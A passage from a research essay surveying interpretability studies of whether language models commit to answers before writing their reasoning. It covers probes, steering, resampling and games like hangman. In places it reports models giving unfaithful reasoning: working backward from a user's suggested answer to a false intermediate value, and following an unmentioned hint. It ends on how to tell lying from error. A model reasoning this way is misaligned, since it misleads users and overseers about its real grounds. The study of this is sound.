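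The written value is wrong. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is 3.8, which rounds down to 3. In degrees, the cosine is about 0.92, and the answer is 4. So the user may have been right, but the written step only appears to confirm his answer. This is one prompt, so it doesn't show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons like this. It adds to the steering experiments because the suggested answer was part of the text, and nobody had pushed the model's activations towards 4.

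### The cause of a step and the reason it states

The written argument gives "the cosine is 0.8" as a reason for concluding that the answer is 4. If the graph is right, though, the user's suggestion of 4 and the coming multiplication caused the model to write that sentence, so the model worked backward from 4 to 0.8.

In the square-root problem, the model wrote 0.8 because it had computed the root, and that is also the reason it gives in the text. A researcher who checked only whether each step had a definite cause would judge the reasoning equally good in both problems.

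To find out what caused a step, a researcher changes the early answer, for instance by having the user suggest 3 instead of 4, and sees whether the step changes. If the model then writes 0.6 instead of 0.8, the suggestion produced the number. To find out whether the answer depends on the step, she instead changes the step and sees whether the answer changes. The two tests can both be positive for the same text, because a model that worked backward from 4 to get 0.8 still uses the 0.8 in the multiplication.

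In the anachronism questions, inserting contrary reasoning usually changed the answer, but removing the reasoning usually did not. The written steps could therefore influence an answer that had not originally depended on them. Either result alone would be misleading, because the first suggests that the model reached its answers by reasoning and the second suggests that the text was irrelevant.

A step written to support a conclusion already chosen can still be true and support that conclusion. A mathematician may guess a theorem before looking for a proof, and the proof can still be valid. Cox and colleagues similarly say that when a model's early answer is right, explaining it after the fact is harmless and can even help. When the early answer is wrong, the model may support it with a false claim, such as that Messi plays basketball. Checking the premises and the logic will catch that claim,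 but if the argument is sound, checking it will not reveal whether the model chose the conclusion first.

The order of conclusion and written reasoning matters to whether a character's remarks have determinate reasons. If an early answer is present in the activations of the prefix and shapes the next step, that step has a cause that every continuation shares. The steering experiments do not establish this for ordinary text, because the researchers supplied the signal. The cosine problem comes closer because the user's 4 is in the prefix. It would remain the cause of "0.8" even if a later random draw led the model to notice the mistake and answer 3. Whether the model usually gives the same answer is a separate question, which only repeated sampling can test.

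Suppose the travel adviser's user had added that she was leaning towards Lisbon. If a researcher showed that an early representation of Lisbon had led the model to mention the evenings and not the cost of flights, the adviser's remark would have a definite cause. But the adviser presents the evenings as what led it to recommend Lisbon, and the user would be mistaken to believe that, even if Lisbon is warm in June.

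The early answer would itself need explaining. In the cosine problem, the user supplied it. The adviser's early answer might come from the user's own leaning, her liking for quiet evenings or a commission from a hotel. Any of these could produce the same representation of Lisbon and, through it, the same remark.

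## What a successful probe does not establish

Much of the evidence that a model has an answer before it writes its reasoning comes from probes. Suppose a probe reads the activation before the travel adviser's reply and correctly predicts "Lisbon" nine times out of ten. It may have found a decision to recommend Lisbon. It may instead have found something about the user's request that the model never uses to choose a city, or only that the word "Lisbon" is coming up, whatever the adviser goes on to recommend. Of these, only a decision could be the reason for the remarks that lead up to the recommendation.

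A probe can predict a model's later output perfectly even if the model has not planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict from the activation at "6" that the model will write "16" five numbers later. The model only has to add 2 each time, so its activations at "6" need not represent 16. The probe can still make the prediction because it has learned the pattern.

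### Information the model does not use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. A probe could still distinguish past from present using these networks' activations about 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It did about as well on networks trained on both tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started one type of network from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82 to 61 percent.

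The adviser's model will likewise encode the user's mention of June, whether or not the month affects its choice of city. If it chooses Lisbon for most users who mention June, a probe can predict the city from the month.

Removing the information is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried this on BERT, an older Google language model. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a linguistic property and how much that property mattered to the model's performance. A newer example is the rhyme that some models encode at a line break but don't rely on there.

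However, if trying to remove information from a network's activations changes nothing, the network may not use that information, or the removal may have been incomplete. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attempt to remove from a network's activations the label it had to produce. The network's performance hardly changed. Since it needed that information, the procedure had probably removed too little of it.

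Information can reach the output without changing the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small numerical example that also works for the adviser. Suppose the model always gives Lisbon a score of 0, and gives Oslo −1 if the user likes bright evenings and −2 if she likes quiet ones. Lisbon scores higher either way, so greedy decoding always chooses it, although a probe could read the user's preference perfectly. Random sampling would reveal a modest influence, because converting the scores to probabilities gives Oslo $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$ for users who like bright evenings and $1/(1+e^2) \approx 0.12$ for the others.

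### Checking what the probe has learned

A powerful probe may have learned the task itself, using little information from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a text. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because these labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label.

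A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on parts of speech and 92.8 percent on random labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the linear one. The probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the linear probe's score is better evidence about the activations because that probe was much worse at memorising random labels.

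A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. In written reasoning, one shortcut is to use an activation's position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's reasoning will recover the solution when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, leaving only position to learn from. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another.

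Comparing a probe with a prediction from the text alone is also useful. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a text-only prediction of a model's decision had an AUC of 0.631. Probes on the activations scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than the text-only prediction within the margin of error. At the end they reached 0.976. Without the text-only score, 0.68 might have looked like weak evidence of an early decision. The high score at the end cannot show that the model had its stated reason before it began writing, because it had already written the explanation by then.

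### Predicting a whole response

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the broadest claims based on probes, that a model has planned at least part of its response as soon as it has read the prompt. By the paper's definition, a model plans a property of its response if a probe can predict that property from the prompt's activations clearly better than chance.

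They tested six properties in eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a solution to a mathematical problem
- the animal that the model introduces into a story
- the option it chooses after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question will be correct
- whether it will agree with a statement exactly when the statement is true

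The probes beat chance on all six, and they still did so on prompts from datasets they had not seen in training.

Several of these properties are predictable from the question, even if the model has no plan. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem tends to get a longer answer than one about the capital of France, and a hard medical question makes a mistake more likely. A probe can therefore predict length or mistakes by recognising the kind of question, even if nothing in the model represents either in advance. Success on new datasets shows that the probe has learned a general pattern, but that pattern could be in the questions.

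Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. These estimates were much worse than the probe's, which the researchers take as a sign that models have plans they cannot report. But the probe had been trained on the actual lengths of the model's answers to many prompts, so it may have been more accurate simply because it had better data.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with the animals and added a causal test. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. The probe worked. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

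They then took two prompts that had led to different animals. In every layer, they replaced the activation at the last token of one prompt with the activation from the other, and let the model continue. If the activation that the probe had read determined the animal, the model should have introduced the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and in most cases the original animal still appeared.

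Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal are seldom specific to it. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words "small" and "curious" would fit a cat just as well. So even if the model had already represented "fox", it doesn't seem to have chosen the earlier words to lead to it.

This is good evidence against a plan stored at the last token of the prompt, where the probe found the information, but weaker evidence against early planning in general. The story's opening sentence remained in place, so the model could still use anything it had computed there. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might share this function, and that the swap worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the other models.

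Dong and colleagues say further investigation is needed to determine whether these representations influence the response. They used only greedy decoding, so each prompt had a single response to predict. They suggest training probes on several sampled responses to each prompt instead, for example ten.

### Computed for later, or merely useful later

Some early information does affect later words, but the model may not have computed it for that purpose. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, the network computes information that a later token will need, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the network computes information it needs to predict the next token, and that information happens to be useful again later.

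Pre-caching can arise because, when a network predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computation at that position and also, through attention, at earlier positions that fed into it. Wu and colleagues trained some networks "myopically", blocking the adjustments to earlier positions. If a myopic network does much worse than a normal one, pre-caching must matter for the task.

They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

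$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is 0, the answer is the current number. When it is 1, the answer is a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers, which is hard to compute all at once. A network does better if it computes and stores each number's sine as the number arrives, although the sine is useless at that position. With $p = 0.3$, the normal network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. Probes confirmed that the normal network computed each sine in advance.

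The result was different for ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measured their prediction loss, where lower is better. The loss was 3.28 for the normal network, 3.40 for the myopic one and 5.33 for one that could not see earlier tokens. The myopic network therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. In other models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the results are more useful for understanding the distinction than for describing today's models.

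*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that the task matters as well. On text generated from an artificial grammar, the activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, they also carried a good deal about tokens further ahead. This again measures only what information the activations contain, so it doesn't show what the model does with that information.

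Breadcrumbs could explain a successful probe in the adviser's case. When the model writes that the evenings matter most, it may represent warm evenings only because it needs them for that sentence. A few tokens later, the same representation may lead it to name Lisbon. A probe applied at the remark about evenings would then predict the city correctly, and the representation would even be a cause of the recommendation. But the adviser would have recommended Lisbon because of the evenings, not the other way around.

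### The next name or the final answer

A model that weighs several options usually names some that it later rejects. Just before it writes one of these names, its activations must contain whatever produces the name. Han and colleagues therefore trained two probes at the same token, one to predict the candidate the model will name next and one to predict its final answer. If the adviser writes "Oslo has lighter evenings, but I recommend Lisbon", the researcher would apply both probes to the activation just before "Oslo". The first should predict Oslo and the second Lisbon.

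Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of synthetic puzzles, each with several candidates and one right answer. Each candidate appears once in the description, in the same role and at a random place, so no superficial clue reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, solved 98.7 percent of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning. Han and colleagues kept the correct solutions and found the first place where the model named a wrong candidate before naming the right one. This gave them 353 puzzles for the main comparison.

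The table shows how often each probe was right, with the chance level in brackets. Chance is higher for the next name because that name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right one would do better than a blind guess.

| Model and task | Next name, percent | Final answer, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) |
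| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 70.5 (21.1) | 16.6 (17.3) |

The third row is weaker evidence because it includes places where the model had already named its final answer. Han and colleagues added these because only 61 of the logic puzzles met the original condition.

To compare the two probes, they subtract the chance level from each score. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, this gives

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

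These scores come from the last of the model's 32 layers, which has to produce the next token, so the next name ought to be easy to read there. But the difference was about as large in layers 20, 24 and 28.

The final answer did become readable shortly before the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the answer, the probe was right 18.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 39.3 percent four tokens before the answer and 85.7 percent one token before, then fell to 38.9 percent two tokens after. The same rise would occur if the probe were just reading the next word, so this probe alone cannot show that the model makes its decision at the last moment.

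A low score for the final answer might also mean that the probe is bad at finding final answers. To check this, Han and colleagues added the vector for the right candidate to each activation and retrained the probe. It was right 97.5 percent of the time with the vector at full strength, 31.7 percent at a tenth of that strength and 24.9 percent at about a thirtieth, compared with 22.1 percent without the vector. The probe can therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this form, but it could still miss an answer that the model encodes in another way.

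There may also be a faint signal that the main comparison, with 353 puzzles, was too small to confirm. When Han and colleagues included places after the right answer had come up, they had 883 puzzles, and the probe found the final answer 23.2 percent of the time, against a chance level of 18.7 percent. That excess passed their threshold for a real effect, while the excess in the main comparison was nearly as large but did not pass.

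They also swapped activations within a single text, replacing the layer 20 activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random place in the same text. The final answer changed in 0.5 percent of cases, and in 0.3 percent when they changed nothing.

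So the activation controls the next name but barely affects the final answer. Han and colleagues point out that the first result is close to inevitable, because the activation just before a name has to contain what produces it. The second result may be partly due to the puzzles. The description still determines the right answer, so a model that solves nearly all of them can recover after naming the wrong candidate along the way. Han and colleagues treat the swap as exploratory, and they had not decided in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no change.

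### When the final answer is easier to read

The order was reversed in another experiment. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions and let it reason at length before answering. Their probe combined activations from the whole text so far, the same design Boppana and colleagues had used to find early answers to recall questions. They compared the two targets wherever the model was about to mention an option other than its final choice.

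Both targets were readable, and the final answer was much easier to read. Over 467 questions, the probe for the next letter beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 62.8. Before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe already beat the baseline by 40.2 points.

On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one 11.5 percent, so it was not simply finding the correct option. It was also not just repeating the text, since copying the last letter mentioned would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

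The difference of 40 points does not measure how much more the model stores about its final answer, because the final answer stays the same throughout a text while the next letter keeps changing. Someone who chose the best single letter for each question with hindsight would be right about the final answer every time, but about the next letter only 57.7 percent of the time. The order of the two scores did not change when Han and colleagues allowed for how far each could rise above its baseline.

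These results support the earlier finding that a model's answer to an easy question can be readable from its internal state long before the model writes it. They also show that a readable answer is not always just a representation of an upcoming word. They do not establish when the model decides, because it could still abandon an answer that is readable early.

Nobody knows why the two experiments disagree. They differed in the model, the task, the type of probe and the places where Han and colleagues applied it. The model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in an exploratory run on the multiple-choice questions, the final answer was also more readable in one of the two layers they tested in Qwen3.5-4B. The other layer gave unreliable results.

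Task difficulty may explain part of this, as it does for the earlier studies of written reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on DecisionDepth without written reasoning, so it probably had no early answer for a probe to find.

Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing both Qwen models on both tasks with the same type of probe. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next name did not train properly. With Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 improved even on their training examples. The researchers reported no scores for these probes, because a probe that has learned nothing cannot show that the information is missing.

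### A steering test that failed

Neither experiment shows what causes the final answer. Han and colleagues tried to find out by steering Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate. They first tested the method at the point where the model writes its final answer, where steering should have been most likely to work. It changed none of 400 answers. Elsewhere, it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so it did have some effect on the model.

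If the check had succeeded, failing to change the answer from an earlier position would have been evidence against an early decision. Because the check failed, the test is not evidence either way. Han and colleagues decline to conclude that the model has no final answer before it writes one, or that naming a candidate helps to cause the decision. They also leave open whether an upcoming word explains the successful probes in other studies.

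### Before calling it a decision

"The model has decided" is a fair reading of a probe's score only if the study also reports:

- how well the text alone and the position in the text predict the answer, and how the probe does on shuffled or random labels
- how well the same kind of probe, at the same position, predicts the next candidate the model will name
- where the score is low, whether the probe can detect a signal that the researchers planted
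- whether changing the activation changes the final answer, with a check that the method is able to change an answer at all
- how often the same answer comes back when the researchers sample the rest of the text again from that position

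## Whether the same answer comes back when the text is regenerated

A probe's accuracy is an average over many prompts, but whether an answer is settled depends on the particular prefix. An answer is settled at a prefix only if the model represents it there, uses it in what follows, and gives it nearly every time the text is regenerated from that point. Probes, steering and patching address the first two conditions. Testing the third requires sampling many continuations from the same prefix.

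### A probe that reads only the lean

Suppose a researcher has 100 yes-or-no prompts, which the model answers in one word. It answers yes with a probability of 0.9 on 50 of them, and no with a probability of 0.9 on the other 50. Her probe detects only which answer is more likely on each prompt. If she labels each prompt with the greedy answer, every label matches the more likely answer and the probe scores 100 percent. If she labels each prompt with one sampled answer, about ten labels don't match and the probe scores about 90 percent. But with either set of labels, each prompt still gives the less likely answer in one regeneration out of ten, so two regenerations of the same prompt agree only 82 percent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

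A model with settled answers could produce the same 90 percent. It might give the same answer to each prompt every time, while the probe gives the wrong result for ten of the prompts. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by regenerating each answer a few dozen times, but not from the probe's score alone.

It therefore matters how the studies of early answers obtained their labels. Dong and colleagues, who probed for six properties of a response, used greedy decoding, so a slight preference produced the same label as a strong one. Cox and colleagues, who read yes-or-no answers before the reasoning began, sampled at temperature 0.7, apparently once per question. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the likelier tokens, so at 0.7 a token with a probability of 0.9 against a single alternative comes up 96 percent of the time.

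Sampled labels do limit how unsettled the answers can have been, because no probe can predict a coin toss. Cox and colleagues' probe reached an AUC of 0.997 for Gemma 2 2B on the anachronism questions, so most of those answers must have been nearly fixed at that temperature. But some may have been wide open. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the questions are coin tosses and that the rest are certain, with as many yeses as noes. A probe that reads the leans perfectly can then go wrong only when it compares two coin-toss questions, where it does no better than chance:

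$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f^2$$

With $f = 0.08$, this gives 0.997. Up to 40 of the 500 test questions could have been coin tosses without lowering the score below that.

Datta and colleagues describe sampling one reasoning text per question, at temperature 0.6, and cutting it off after each sentence. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they recorded the most probable answer at each cut. Like greedy decoding, this hides how close the alternatives were. An answer that stays the same throughout one text might still differ in another text sampled from the same question.

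### Sampling again at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how the likely answer changes as a model writes. They took one greedy response from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. At each token, they listed every next token with a probability of at least 5 percent and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then computed the probability of each final answer $a$ at that point:

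$$o_t(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{prefix})\, P(a \mid \text{prefix}, w)$$

Here $w$ runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the travel adviser has written "the evenings matter most, and in June they are", and the next word will be "warm" with probability 0.7 or "light" with probability 0.3. If 95 percent of the continuations from "warm" recommend Lisbon, but 20 percent of those from "light" do, the probability of Lisbon before the next word is drawn is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.725$. Afterward, it is either 0.95 or 0.20. Bigelow and colleagues call a token with such a large effect a forking token.

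They analysed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks and used a statistical test to look for sudden changes. The test found at least one in 63 percent of responses when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43 percent on general-knowledge questions and none on a simple coin-flip puzzle. In most responses without a sudden change, GPT-3.5 was confident of one answer throughout.

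One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The model then named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and almost all the probability moved to that answer. The model's confidence in its final answer would have looked like about 40 percent at the first token and about 100 percent at the last. If the program had drawn "Robin" instead of "Mia", the final answers would have been quite different.

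Some forks came at words that seem unrelated to the answer. In an arithmetic problem about electricity use, the most likely result was either $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such models may decide what to say as they go along, whereas a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" will seldom change the story to fit. The rhyme experiments show that models do not always write this way, but the suggestion fits the actress question well.

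Thirty samples give only a rough estimate, so some small movements in these probabilities may be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 200 continuations for each likely next token, using 100 multiple-choice questions and two open models of 8 billion parameters, one trained to reason at length. The probabilities mostly stayed level or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp forks. The remaining jitter shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as random error should. So most tokens hardly affect the answer, at least in models of this size on questions of this kind.

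The same statistics can be used to calculate how many regenerations are needed to support a claim that an answer was settled. If all $n$ regenerations agree, other answers could still occur at a rate of up to $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, at 95 percent confidence. This limit is 26 percent after ten regenerations, 3 percent after 100 and 1.5 percent after 200.

### Steering before and after a fork

Sampling shows when the probabilities change but not whether anything inside the model changes with them. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combined sampling with steering and probes on Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta.

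In the main example, a shop makes a 10 percent profit by selling a book for 27.50, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3 percent profit. The model calculated the cost correctly, then wrote that it would work out the "loss" and ended with a 3 percent loss. Many continuations generated from just before the word "loss" reached the correct answer, but very few did when the text included it.

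The researchers built a steering vector from 500 responses that ended in the correct answer and 500 that did not. They added it from a given token onwards and sampled ten continuations. They measured success as the share of correct answers minus the share expected without steering. Steering worked fairly well up to the word "loss", then its effect dropped almost to zero. Across token positions, success correlated with the unsteered probability of the correct answer at 0.57 on logarithmic scales.

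Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model has not yet committed to an answer. But the word "loss" also entered the text at that point, and every later token could draw on it through attention. The vector may have failed because it could not outweigh that word, which would not require any further internal commitment. They also took the vector from late in the responses, where the final answer had probably already appeared, so it may work less well at earlier positions. They tried steering on only four questions.

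Their second experiment comes closer to what the 90 percent example requires, because the probes had to predict the probability of each final answer. For ten questions, they trained linear probes to do this from the activation at a given token. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and actual probabilities match. At layer 8, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer with certainty.

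A probe on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, processing the same text, had an error of 0.19, so most of the information was available from the text alone. Llama's own activations may have added information about its particular tendencies, or Gemma's may be harder to use for this purpose. The test tokens also came from the same responses as the training tokens. Since the probabilities change little from one token to the next, a probe can do well by identifying which part of a response a token comes from. The result suggests that a model's activations can carry information about how open its answer is, but ten questions and one small model are not enough to show how generally this holds.

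### Decisions that take shape in the writing

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single text is not enough to understand a reasoning model, because the model could have written many others. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight whose answers varied. On these eight, the model chose to interview the candidate in an average of 46.3 percent of runs.

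The researchers chose these prompts because the decisions varied, so the figure doesn't measure how common such cases are. But it shows that a model can give a firm verdict with reasons when the prompt makes either decision about equally likely. They also regenerated text from each sentence of many responses and found which kinds of sentence affected the decision. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. A probe applied before the reasoning could at best have detected that the decision was still open.

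A model may also settle on an answer gradually, with no single sentence that decides it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a certain wrong option. For each question, they took a response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

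### Thinking of a number

All these questions had a correct answer or at least material to judge. A choice that the prompt leaves entirely open is more like picking the secret object in a game of twenty questions. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They followed this with a fixed reply in which the model appeared to confirm that it had. The user then asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?", and the researchers repeated this 200 times for each number.

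An honest player who has picked one number says yes to that number and no to the other nine. Even if the player picks a new number every game, the rates of yes must therefore add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the user asks about } i) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they denied nearly every number. A model could conceivably hold a number and deny it, but its answers provide no evidence that it does.

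Three models had totals between 0.98 and 1.2, but this is limited evidence that they had chosen a number, because a model that says yes to every number 10 percent of the time also has a total of 1. The text before the question was the same in every run, as in Shkolnikov's thought experiment, so any number the network held had to be the same too. A stricter test is therefore whether one number gets a yes almost every time and the others almost never do. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but it said yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of runs, to 6 in 20 percent and to 8 in 12.5 percent.

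When Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1, this model said yes to 7 in 89.5 percent of runs and the total was 0.985. That looks much more like a player who has picked 7. But the model may have formed this preference only on reading the question, since 7 is also the number people tend to name when asked to pick one. The total also depended on how many numbers the model could choose from. With three numbers, it was 2.18, so the model must have accepted several incompatible guesses. With 20, it was 0.08. This suggests the model was partly judging how likely a guess was to be right, although the totals in between rose and fell irregularly.

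### Consistent answers without a choice

Contradictions are a less reliable sign that a model has chosen nothing. In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, for example in weight or length. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 percent of games. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object. But when they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, the rate rose only to 27.5 percent. Most of the failures must therefore have another cause.

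Conversely, a model can stay consistent without having chosen anything. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) had models play twenty questions with a secret word from a list of 80 to 100. A model lost only if one of its answers contradicted an earlier one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 95.5 percent of games and the cheaper Flash-Lite in 82.5 percent. The score doesn't show whether a model had picked a word or had kept several possibilities open, as Shanahan and colleagues describe.

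Huang and colleagues' third experiment has a similar ambiguity. The model had to think of four numbers, then follow instructions to copy, move and discard them. Whatever the four numbers are, the last one remaining always equals one set aside earlier. When asked for both at the end, most models without written reasoning gave matching numbers in fewer than 15 percent of games. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so every time, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 36 percent of games.

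The replies in which DeepSeek-R1 appeared to carry out each step were fixed text, so it could invent four numbers when the final question came and work through the whole routine then. Written reasoning made its final answers consistent with each other, but the earlier reply that it had thought of four numbers may still have been false.

### Writing the secret down

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* tests for a single choice more directly. Four open models played the host in hangman, who thinks of a word while the other player guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked for the word. In the others, they asked about five words that fitted the game so far, including the one revealed in the first branch. The model passed if it confirmed that word and rejected the other four. In a second game, the models played a patient with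 a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose.

The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed. In the first column, the model saw only the visible conversation. In the second, it also saw all its hidden reasoning from earlier turns. In the third, it kept short private notes, which it rewrote at every turn.

| Game and model | No hidden text | Hidden reasoning kept | Short private notes |
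|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| Hangman, gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3-32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3-235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3-32B | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3-235B | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Without hidden text, the models failed in different ways. The smallest model usually rejected every word, including the one it named in the other branch, while gpt-oss-120b often confirmed several words. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.3, which should have made it easier for the models to give the same answer twice.

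Hidden text largely solves the problem in hangman. It is less reliable in the diagnosis game, especially for Qwen3-32B, which tended to reveal the illness during the conversation. This counted as a failure, even though a patient who reveals a diagnosis may well have settled on one. Four commercial-style memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, did not help in hangman, where nobody had said the secret word. The best of them reached 14 percent.

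The paper also offers a proof that no system limited to the visible conversation can both leave more than one secret possible and answer consistently with one fixed secret. Two games can have the same visible history but different secret words. If the next guess is a letter that only one of the words contains, the correct replies differ. But the system has the same text to work from in both games, so it must reply with the same probabilities and cannot be right in both.

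This proves less than the paper claims. A host who always plays "jazz" needs no private notes, even though the visible conversation leaves other words open and every answer fits "jazz". The proof rules out different secrets behind the same text, as the shared activations already imply, but a network could still settle on one particular word whenever it reads a given prompt. The finding that these four models do not do so reliably comes from experiments.

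The success of private notes also does not show that activations can hold a free choice, because the model can reread the word at every turn. Several words may be possible until the model writes its first note, when a random draw picks one. After that, the host's answers can depend on a definite word that the other player cannot see.

### Answers the prompt fixes and answers it leaves open

The evidence for early commitment is strongest where the prompt nearly determines the answer. Models hardly ever changed their choice of tool as they reasoned, and probes could decode answers to recall questions before the first reasoning step. In both cases the prompt supplies most of what the model needs, so the model can reach the same answer each time it reads the text. An instruction to think of any word supplies almost nothing that would determine which word the model picks.

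However, a model can give the same answer every time without having represented it early. In Xu and colleagues' digit-counting task, the sequence determined the correct answer from the start, but probes could read it only at the end of the count. A model that counts reliably would give the same answer in every regeneration, even though its activations did not represent that answer when it began. Regeneration from the start of a response and probing therefore cannot replace each other.

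Many requests fall between these extremes. The résumés gave the model plenty to consider but left some decisions close to even. The number game left the choice free, but one model still strongly favoured 7. If such a preference were strong enough, nearly every regeneration would give the same number. A researcher would still have to show that the model represented the number before the user asked, and that this representation affected its answers. The study by Huang and colleagues and the hangman experiment measured only what the models wrote, so neither tested this.

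Whether the travel adviser has a fixed answer likewise depends on the request. If the user asks for warm evenings by the sea, the adviser will probably name Lisbon in almost every regeneration, and the model may well represent Lisbon before the reply begins. If she asks the adviser to secretly pick one of the two cities and answer her questions about it, these experiments give little reason to expect a fixed choice unless the model can write it down.

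## Evidence about the motive behind a statement

A researcher can learn from an early answer what a character will say, but not why. If the travel adviser's "I have no stake in which city you choose" is false, the adviser may have lied, made an honest mistake or made something up, and the words are the same in all three cases. Some researchers try to tell these cases apart by sampling the model's replies again, and others look for the difference in its activations.

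### Three ways of saying something false

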